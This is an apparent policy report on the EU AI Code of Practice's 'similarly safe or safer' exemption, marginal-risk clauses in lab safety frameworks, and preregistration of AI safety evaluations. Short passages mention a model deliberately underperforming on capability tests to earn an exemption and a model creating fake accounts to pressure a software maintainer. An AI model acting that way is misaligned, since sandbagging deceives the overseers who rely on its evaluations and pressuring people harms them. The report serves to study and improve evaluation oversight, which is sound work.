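Appendix 2 is partly meant to limit the heavy duties to a few companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to meet them. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls the idea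 of "safer models" a broad clause that helps keep the Code focused on the frontier.

### Choosing a safe reference model

The developer needs a **safe reference model** and has to justify the choice separately for each systemic risk. A model can qualify if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. It can also qualify if it was on the market before 10 July 2025. In both cases, there must be no reasonable grounds to think the risk is unacceptable.

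Under the clause for older models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could each serve as a reference without going through the Code's assessment, because all three were on sale by its cutoff date. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, models released before 2 August 2025 also don't have to comply with the Act until August 2027.

An older model may not be low-risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A new model with the same knowledge of biology but weaker protections would be more dangerous than Opus 4, so a developer using Opus 4 as its reference has to compare safeguards as well as test scores.

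The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes a developer has this visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces).

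Hardly any company has that information about a rival's closed model. Even when anyone can download a model's parameters, an assessor needs more than those. The text doesn't forbid other comparisons, and a developer could argue that it has sufficient visibility by some other means, but in practice the condition largely limits developers to comparisons with their own models. This limit is sensible because GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across companies, which use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

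### What the new model has to satisfy

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, its scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
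3. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

These scores measure dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting work with viruses, so a lower score is safer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls them capability benchmarks. A new flagship model is better at nearly everything, so it will usually fail. The rule is much more useful for a cheaper model, or for an update that changes a model's style or speed.

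Anthropic made a similar argument for Claude Opus 5, saying it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, though this doesn't mean Anthropic relied on Appendix 2. Comparing overall capability would also be too loose for the Code, because a model that is weaker on average can still be better at designing a pathogen.

Capability scores are a poor guide to risks that depend on a model's tendencies, such as hacking without permission. Only the condition about known differences covers these risks, but a developer who looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring proper evaluations of tendencies as well as capabilities, and by calling for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information.

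If the reference model later loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risk was unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. At the recent pace of releases, a developer could replace the model that relied on the reference before the six months are up.

### What the status buys

| Duty under the Code | Effect of "similarly safe or safer" status |
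|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Waived for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived for that risk |
| Six-monthly report updates for the developer's most capable models | Waived if the status covers every identified risk |
| Published summary of the model report | Waived |
| Full report to the AI Office | Still required, with reasons for claiming the status |
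| Reports of serious incidents | Still required |

The clause on publication doesn't cover a model that has the status for one risk but not for another. Since the status applies to one risk at a time, the sensible reading is that the developer may leave out only its findings on a risk for which the model has the status.

These concessions remove outside checks when a developer is relying on its own judgement. The AI Office still sees the developer's argument, but the public may not, and no independent tester has to repeat the comparison. Developers can save considerable time and resources, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, as well as staff and computing time.

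### Appendix 2 as a non-inferiority test

Parts of the rule are stricter than the claims in most system cards. A developer has to justify its reference model and compare one specific version with another. The new model has to pass on every relevant benchmark, not just most of them.

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, the confidence level or the minimum power needed to turn this into a statistical test. The glossary mentions large enough samples, statistical significance and power as ways of showing that an evaluation is sound, but lets the developer decide what sample size is enough. METR's template repeats the phrase "negligible margin of error" without adding a number.

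The phrase can be read in two ways. It might let a developer treat two scores as equal whenever the difference is within the test's margin of error, which would make a smaller test easier to pass. Or it might require the margin of error itself to be negligible, which would take a large test. The second reading fits the wording better, and it is the only one that makes sense alongside a duty to add a safety margin for uncertainty.

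The choice matters a lot for lightweight benchmarks. If two models both score 60% on 200 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes the new model being almost ten percentage points more capable. A developer that considers an increase of two points negligible could rule out a larger one only if the new model scored nearly eight points lower on the test.

Even when a model clearly fails on a benchmark, the developer may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk. This allowance is reasonable when a model improves at textbook chemistry that any student knows. It also means that the developer makes the final judgement about risk after seeing the scores.

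A developer normally wants its model to do well in a capability test, but here a low score earns an exemption. Clumsy prompts, a short time limit or deliberate underperformance by the new model would all help it qualify. A benchmark that is too easy for both models would also help, since both could score 98% and still differ greatly on harder problems. The Code requires developers to draw out a model's full abilities and guard against deliberate underperformance, so an honest evaluation should avoid most of these problems. An outside evaluator would be the natural person to check, but developers don't need one for a model that qualifies.

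There is a good case for not setting a numerical margin in the Code. The Code covers very different dangers, and a two-point gain could be trivial on one benchmark and alarming on another. Any margin fixed in July 2025 would probably have suited benchmarks that nobody uses now, and the AI Office only has to review the Code every two years. Nobody knows how benchmark points translate into attacks, so an official number might look more scientific than it is.

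But this only justifies letting developers choose the numbers, not letting them keep the choice vague. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is judging compliance by definitions that developers partly set. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal such choices without dictating them. For Appendix 2, a developer could state its margin, confidence level and number of questions in the report it already has to send, preferably before testing. The AI Office could then object to a margin of ten points, which it can't easily do if the developer reports only that the scores were similar.

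### Has anyone used it?

There is no public record of a developer using Appendix 2, but that is weak evidence that nobody has, because a developer that uses it gives its reasons in a report to the AI Office and does not have to publish a summary. METR's template shows how a company could write Appendix 2 into its policy, but METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer.

The AI Office has said more about a related issue, the clauses in companies' own policies that let them respond to a less careful competitor. It chairs a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code, and the taskforce discussed the safety chapter on 17 July 2026. Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* both report that the meeting covered these clauses. Neither mentions any discussion of Appendix 2.

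### Matching a less careful competitor

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy describing which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards those require. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found 13 such frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them explicitly or implicitly measured a model's risk against what competitors had already released.

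OpenAI's April 2025 framework was among the most explicit in allowing this. OpenAI could reduce its own requirements if another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, provided that the reduction did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI promised to announce any such change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information supporting its assessment.

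Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then press for US regulation to reduce the total risk. Its original 2023 policy had allowed it to lower safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments.

The other four were less direct. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while Microsoft and Amazon considered how much a model added to the tools people already had. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September, but kept a provision for adjusting security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. Such wording can change within months, which is another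 reason to date any claim that relies on it.

All these clauses concern **marginal risk**, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The argument for them is that if a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, a second company's strict filters may prevent little harm, while costing that company money and annoying legitimate users. The Code applies similar reasoning to theft, exempting a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

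Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is often a sensible measure, but they think competitors are a troublesome baseline. A company has to show that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, but the rival's public results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Overestimating the danger of the rival's model would lead the company to remove safeguards it should have kept.

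The developer also has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and a tester who sees only a model's answers may miss them. Two companies can also protect equally well with different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Appendix 2 would rule out most of these comparisons for lack of visibility.

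Finally, the company has to show that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. It could fail to show this even if its comparison with the rival is accurate. Suppose a rival with 10 million users gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each year, and a company with 500 million users does so to one in a million. Together they give such advice to 600 people a year. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, it can truthfully describe itself as no less safe than the rival, but the total rises to 5,100.

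The argument for matching a rival's safety is stronger for deliberate misuse, because a determined attacker can look for the weakest model. But an attacker may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A second unprotected model also gives attackers an alternative if the first company repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model.

Williams and colleagues also worry about several companies having such clauses. One reckless release could lead many of them to lower their safeguards at once. Or each could accept a small increase in risk and become part of the baseline for the next, so that risk accumulates as it does through successive non-inferiority tests. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's would slow this, but every company could still end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

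Other industries also compare risks, but usually against a better reference point. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (French initials for "globally at least as good"), a European transport principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

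Maiziere reports that the AI Office's position at the July 2026 meeting was that companies could rely on a marginal-risk clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. Maiziere considers this much narrower than some descriptions of the clauses. CADE's account agrees. Neither account describes what evidence would be enough. Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if the systemic risks from *its* model are acceptable, and a competitor's bad behaviour is not an obvious reason to accept more of them.

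### Medical devices and their ancestors

For about 50 years, section 510(k) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let companies get a new medical device cleared by showing its "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, called the **predicate**. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

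When Congress created this system in 1976, it let devices already on sale serve as predicates, much as the Code does for models from before July 2025. Many of those devices had never had a government safety review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court therefore agreed with a lower court that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) and recommended replacing the process with a new framework.

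A cleared device can itself serve as a predicate for later devices, which creates long chains. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the origins of the ASR XL, a hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. Its ancestry included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. DePuy had obtained clearance without a clinical trial of the implant, even though its combination of features was new.

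Evidence beyond a single bad implant also gives cause for concern about these chains. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied devices cleared through this route that later had the most serious class of recall. Among those with identifiable predicates, 44% had at least one predicate with such a recall of its own. Recalled devices were about six times as likely as similar devices without a recall to have such a predicate. Part of this link may arise because some types of device are risky whoever makes them, so the study doesn't prove that the predicates caused the later failures.

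The Code handles a discredited reference better than device law does. It requires an AI developer to replace a failed reference model or complete the missing assessment within six months, whereas the recall of a predicate device doesn't automatically cancel the clearance of later devices that trace their clearance to it.

It is less clear whether the Code prevents chains, where one exempted model serves as the reference for the next. A new reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it because of its similarity to an older one arguably hasn't. But a developer could reply that the model completed everything the Code required of it. The AI Office could settle this by ruling that a model that used the exemption for a risk can't serve as the reference for that risk until outside evaluators have tested it.

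## What should be fixed before the tests are run?

Under the European Code, a developer can look at its scores before deciding whether a gain in capability is too minor to matter. For most system cards, the developer can also make nearly every other choice after seeing the scores. Suppose it has five benchmarks, three judges, four late snapshots of its new model, and three older or rival models to compare it with. It then has 180 possible comparisons and may announce only one.

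This can mislead the public even if nobody intends it to. A team that gets a bad score will look hard for faults in the judge and usually find some, because all judges have faults, while a team that gets a good score has less reason to look. Medical researchers limit this problem through **preregistration**, which means writing down their choices and depositing the plan with somebody else before they have any data.

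### Twenty chances to find a difference

If two models are equally safe, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference. With twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Half of the false positives would favour the older model, and a developer is unlikely to advertise those. But the chance of at least one that favours the new model is still about 40%.

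The **family-wise error rate** is the chance of at least one false positive in a whole set of tests. It matters for *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), which compared every pair of seven small models on the same 250 attack prompts. Of the 21 pairs, 14 differed significantly. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests because, they said, their study was exploratory.

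The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 21 pairs would need a p-value below about 0.0024. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% even when the tests are related, as they are here because each model appears in six pairs. On the published rates, nine of the 14 differences would still be significant. Six of those nine are between Mistral-7B, against which 62% of the attacks succeeded, and the other six models. The difference between Gemma2-9B (26.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (18.4%) would no longer be significant, because its p-value is about 0.04.

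With twenty comparisons, Bonferroni's correction requires about 1.9 times as many scenarios for each comparison to keep 80% power. Ordered testing can require fewer. The researcher lists the comparisons in order of importance, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that isn't significant. A false claim is possible only if the first comparison in the list with no real difference comes out significant, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

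Suppose Meta wanted to claim that Llama-3-8B, which had the lowest rate at 17.2%, was safer than each of the other six models. A Bonferroni correction for six comparisons would support the claim against three of them. Testing in order from the most vulnerable model to the least would support it against four. But if Meta had started with the closest competitor, Llama-3.1-8B, the first test would have failed and Meta would have had to stop with nothing to claim. The plan has to specify the order, because a developer that had already seen the results could pick the order that supported the most claims.

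These corrections only work for tests that the reader knows about. Niloy and Rahaman disclose that they decided to count responses labelled partially harmful, as well as those labelled harmful, after seeing their AI judge's results. If they had counted only the responses labelled harmful, six pairs of models would differ significantly by Fisher's exact test, all involving Mistral-7B. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models according to a simple rule based on refusal phrases, and the second least vulnerable according to the judge. Most researchers disclose less about such alternatives.

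### What registration did in medicine

A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare a trial's primary and secondary outcomes. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

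Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. The drugs might have been less promising, but nearly all had been through earlier studies and had FDA approval.

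Two explanations are harder to dismiss. General care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running the trials. Since registration and date coincide perfectly in this sample, the study can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show causation.

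The paper's most persuasive evidence comes from the 25 registered trials, 12 of which found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half the trials might have reported a success.

Other studies of registration disagree. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%), compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found that registered trials were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug. Registration removes an opportunity to choose, but it is uncertain how many false claims it prevents.

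Setting a plan in advance helps less if nobody compares it with what is later reported. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015, and found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58. The published papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new. Researchers may change an outcome for good reasons, so *COMPare* counted any openly declared change as correct.

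The team sent 58 correction letters to the journals, which published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the papers had broken. An AI developer's registered plan would do little good unless someone could check the reported results against it and publish the discrepancies.

### Publishing the best of many scores

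The best-documented case of selection in AI concerns capability. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in one month before it released Llama 4. A developer could withhold the scores of the versions it didn't release.

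Reporting only the best score misleads readers even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two scores of the identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the amount of random variation in the simulation that showed gains of 50 to 100 points from private testing. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that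 it disappears as new users vote on the released model.

LMArena is right about the simulation, because the size of the gain depends almost entirely on how noisy each score is. But the criticism stands even if the intervals overlap. If 27 identical models each had a 95% interval of about 21 points on either side, roughly as in the experiment, the highest score would on average be about 21 points too high. Fresh votes would eventually correct this, but developers announce their scores on launch day. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The blogger Simon Willison considered the unpublished scores the most interesting point and was disappointed that LMArena didn't address them in its first reply.

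Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer". According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

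A lucky score on a safety test isn't corrected by new votes, as it can be on a leaderboard. Suppose a developer has ten snapshots of a new model, all of which truly fail in 3.3% of scenarios, and tests each on a separate set of 1,000. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 2.5%. If the old model also fails 3.3% of the time, the developer could report a quarter fewer failures when nothing has improved. To avoid this, the developer can choose a snapshot however it likes, then retest it on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

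### How common is selective reporting?

Readers usually can't tell why a developer chose its tests, or whether it ran others and left them out. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell et al., 2026) found very little about either in recent system cards from some of the largest developers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, about half had scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Different test settings could explain many of these differences.

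*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also provides evidence against widespread selective reporting of benchmarks. It compared models' performance on benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with their performance on other benchmarks. If developers were training for the publicised tests or reporting only flattering ones, their models should have looked better on those, but the study found no statistically significant sign of this. The finding doesn't rule out selection by one company at one launch, and the study measured capability, not safety.

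For safety claims, studies have mainly shown that researchers have many choices to make. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied different scoring methods to five safety benchmarks. The choice of scorer changed the results more than the choice of prompts did, and the middle rankings were unstable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety. In one exploratory analysis, the study tried 384 combinations of reasonable choices. This method, called a specification curve, is a good supplement to preregistration because it shows whether a result holds under most of the choices the researchers could have made.

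Some organisations don't state what would count as passing. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding page for a project that certifies when evaluators fixed their criteria, describes a check of 29 case studies from the sandbox. The project's founder could work out the decision rule in only three. He stands to benefit from finding such gaps, but he published his judgement on each document.

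### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose a developer wants to replace Model A with Model B in a general chat service and to claim that B is no less safe. A plan for that comparison could look like this:

| Choice | What the developer writes down before testing |
|---|---|
| Claim | B is no less safe than A for adults who use the chat service in English or Spanish |
| Versions | The exact snapshot, standing instructions, tools and filters for each model; one run with the full safeguards and one with the outer filters off |
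| Comparator | A, because customers use it now; for any claim about rivals, a rule that determines which rivals to include |
| Primary endpoints | The share of harmful requests the model helps with, and the share of legitimate requests it refuses |
| Margins | One percentage point for harmful help and two for needless refusal, with reasons |
| Sample | 6,700 harmful and 2,500 legitimate requests, drawn at random from a sealed pool |
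| Judge | The judging model and its instructions; people who don't know which model wrote a response label a sample from each |
| Analysis | A 95% interval for each difference, with results paired by request and grouped by template |
| Other comparisons | A list in a fixed order |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after the last request |
| Failed runs | One retry with the same settings; after that, a failed run counts against B and in favour of A |
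| Publication | All results by a stated date, whatever they show |

The plan has two primary endpoints because a developer can easily reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse more. Refusals can also cause harm, for instance when someone asks about a dangerous drug interaction. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered medical benchmark, therefore scores models both for giving harmful advice and for withholding help.

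Model B has to pass the tests on both endpoints. This requires no correction for multiple tests, because passing one test by luck isn't enough to earn the claim. But B has two chances to fail, so each test needs more power. The sample sizes assume that requests are independent and that A helps with 3.3% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of legitimate ones. With these sample sizes, if B is exactly as good as A, it has a 90% chance of passing each test and about an 81% chance of passing both.

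A stopping rule set in advance keeps the developer from ending the test as soon as chance produces a significant difference. Suppose two models are equally safe, and the developer tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the requests, stopping if it finds one. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. A developer that wants to check early can use a standard method that sets a stricter threshold for each check, as long as the plan specifies the method.

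The rule for failed runs can decide the result. *IatroBench*'s plan was to exclude empty responses and test whether each of six models caused more than a set amount of harm by withholding help. The researchers later gave GPT-5.2's empty responses a high harm score instead. Under the original rule, five of the six models exceeded the set amount, but GPT-5.2's result was not significant (p = 0.08). Readers know this because the researchers published a table of every departure from their plan. The rule proposed here for Model B is harsh, since crashes in 1% of its runs could use up the whole margin, but it gives the developer a good reason to fix the crashes.

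The developer may not know the final snapshot when it writes the plan. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* suggests registering some choices before training and the rest after training but before anyone opens the test data. An AI developer could fix the endpoints, margins and comparator in the first step and name the snapshot in the second.

The same plan works for a claim about capability, with a few changes. The developer should set the same step limits and effort for both models and let the rival's maker, or someone else who wants that model to do well, suggest its settings. Developers are particularly tempted to be selective about comparators when making capability claims. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that developers often choose which competitors to include, run the competitors' tests themselves, and then choose which benchmarks to report.

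### Registering a plan without leaking the test

A developer can publish all of this plan except the requests, which could otherwise end up in a model's training data. To show later that the requests haven't changed, the developer can give a sealed copy to a third party or publish a **hash**, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. After the test, the developer gives the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to check that it matches the published one.

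*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties that such a commitment needs. It must reveal nothing about the contents, and it must prevent anyone from passing off different contents later. A plain hash of a short prompt may lack the first property, because an outsider can hash guesses until one matches. Adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

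A hash also doesn't show when somebody made it. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes hashes of 15 planning documents but notes that they don't prove the plans came before the data. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for file times recorded on the researchers' own computer. A third party therefore has to record the date. The PRML project does this by hashing a nine-field file and getting a time stamp from an independent authority. As its founder says, this shows that the evaluator fixed the pass mark first, but not that the result is correct.

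A developer could also cheat by sealing twenty different plans and opening only the one that its results happen to satisfy. To prevent this, the registry should publish each plan's title, date and deadline for results as soon as the plan arrives. Anyone could then see which plans had passed their deadline without results.

An auditor may also want to check the quality of the secret requests. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a way to do this without revealing them all. The developer hashes each request separately and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that neither side controls determines which requests the developer must reveal. If the developer reveals 10% of them, an auditor is almost certain to see at least one of 50 flawed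 requests, but has only a 10% chance of seeing a flaw that affects a single request.

This makes the sample random, but it doesn't show that the developer registered the right items. A developer could also register the same items several times and reveal only the sample that looks best. With ten flawed items among 1,000, five attempts would raise its chance of getting a sample with none of them from 35% to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the two sides agree in advance on one name for the registration, which the servers accept only once.

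### Fast releases, surprises and training to the test

A plan fixed in advance can still be usable when models change every few weeks. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol that takes advantage of the fast releases. It is for researchers who use language models to classify data and might keep rewording their instructions until they get the answer they want. The researcher registers the whole procedure, including a rule for choosing the model, and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

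Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. Set-ups that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next model about 73% of the time. They then registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026 and waited for the next eligible model, which was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to produce one on Grok 4.20.

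A developer could likewise register one standing protocol and apply it to each release, adding only the version and date. Unlike the researchers in Thomas and colleagues' example, a developer controls the next model and could train it for the registered test. But the example still shows that a plan can remain usable after the models it was written for are replaced. Planning also doesn't have to slow testers down. According to Carro and colleagues, AISI said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

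Another objection is that the worst problems are often ones that nobody thought to include in a plan. AISI, for example, did not set out to learn whether Mythos 5 would create fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Exploratory red teaming, in which people attack a model in whatever way seems promising, is essential for finding such behaviour. Developers can still do it after registering a plan, but they have to report the results separately. To claim that the new model does better on a newly discovered problem, a developer can write fresh scenarios, register a second plan and test both models.

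A claim that a model is safer should require stronger proof than a warning that it is dangerous. Correcting for multiple tests protects the public from false claims of safety, but developers should not use it to dismiss a warning. If a developer runs 100 tests and the new model gives out a working recipe for a nerve agent in one of them, the developer should fix the problem and disclose it, even if the result is not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

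The most serious objection is that once everyone knows a particular test will decide a claim, developers will train their models to pass it, perhaps without making them safer in general. This can happen even if developers don't know the exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this benchmark uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't show how much the model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

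A plan can fix the method for writing the questions and the rule for sampling them without fixing the questions themselves. Someone outside the developer's training team can then produce a new set after the final snapshot exists. NIST does something similar in a voluntary programme announced in July 2026. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST supplies data that developers haven't seen before, initially for image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

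*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that hiding a test's answers makes it harder for outsiders to verify results and analyse errors. Secret tests also depend on trust that developers will not train on them. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, used it to advertise its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement not to train on it. A sensible compromise is to retire each set of questions after one or two releases and then publish it.

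### Who has tried it?

Researchers have made several detailed proposals since 2025. Carro and colleagues' PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases and requires a time-stamped plan at the end of the third, before evaluators collect any data. They may keep the plan private or share it only with a trusted reviewer, but must explain any departures from it in the final report. Two members of the team work at the European AI Office, though the paper isn't the Office's policy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers announce in advance what kind of evidence would indicate a substantial increase in chemical or biological risk.

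In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Manifund's page, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

Some studies, including *IatroBench*, have registered their tests in advance. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a study of what system cards and benchmark papers disclose, registered three hypotheses and then reported that the evidence supported only one. A study without a registered plan might have omitted the other two.

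None of these studies supports a developer's claim that its new model is safer than its old one, and registrations for such claims seem to be very rare. Reuel and colleagues' records of 635 benchmarks have a field for a preregistration link, which is empty in every record. That probably understates the practice a little, since the sources they used may not have asked for a link. In August 2026, PRML's founder described adoption of tools like his as close to zero. He has promised to stop active development unless, by 1 February 2027, someone requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, a customer pays for one, or a widely used testing framework includes the tool.

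## What proof does the law demand for a comparative advertising claim?

US advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that lacks this evidence without having to prove the claim false. However, no law requires a developer to register its test plan before calling a model safer.

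### A reasonable basis, held in advance

The reasonable basis rule comes from a 1972 FTC case about Un-Burn, a Pfizer product that was supposed to numb the nerves in sunburned skin. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) recounts that the FTC concluded buyers shouldn't have to take an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product works. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* points out that a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if it is true. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule.

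In a policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) explained that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies having a reasonable basis for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had no such basis. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (2013), the FTC can therefore prove deception by showing either that the claim is false or that the company had no reasonable basis for it. The claim must also matter to buyers. Safety claims usually do, and FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists safety among its examples of claims that matter.

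Evidence that arrives after the claim is made has only limited use. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, and how broad an order to impose. A developer that claims on Monday that its new model is safer and finishes its tests on Friday has broken the rule even if the results are excellent, though the FTC would probably not sue.

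How much evidence is enough depends on six considerations, known as the **Pfizer factors**. The right-hand column applies them to an AI developer's claim that its model gives fewer harmful answers than a rival's:

| Pfizer factor | Application to the claim |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | It is specific and concerns safety, so a general impression of the model isn't enough |
| Type of product | Customers can't easily check a chatbot's safety for themselves |
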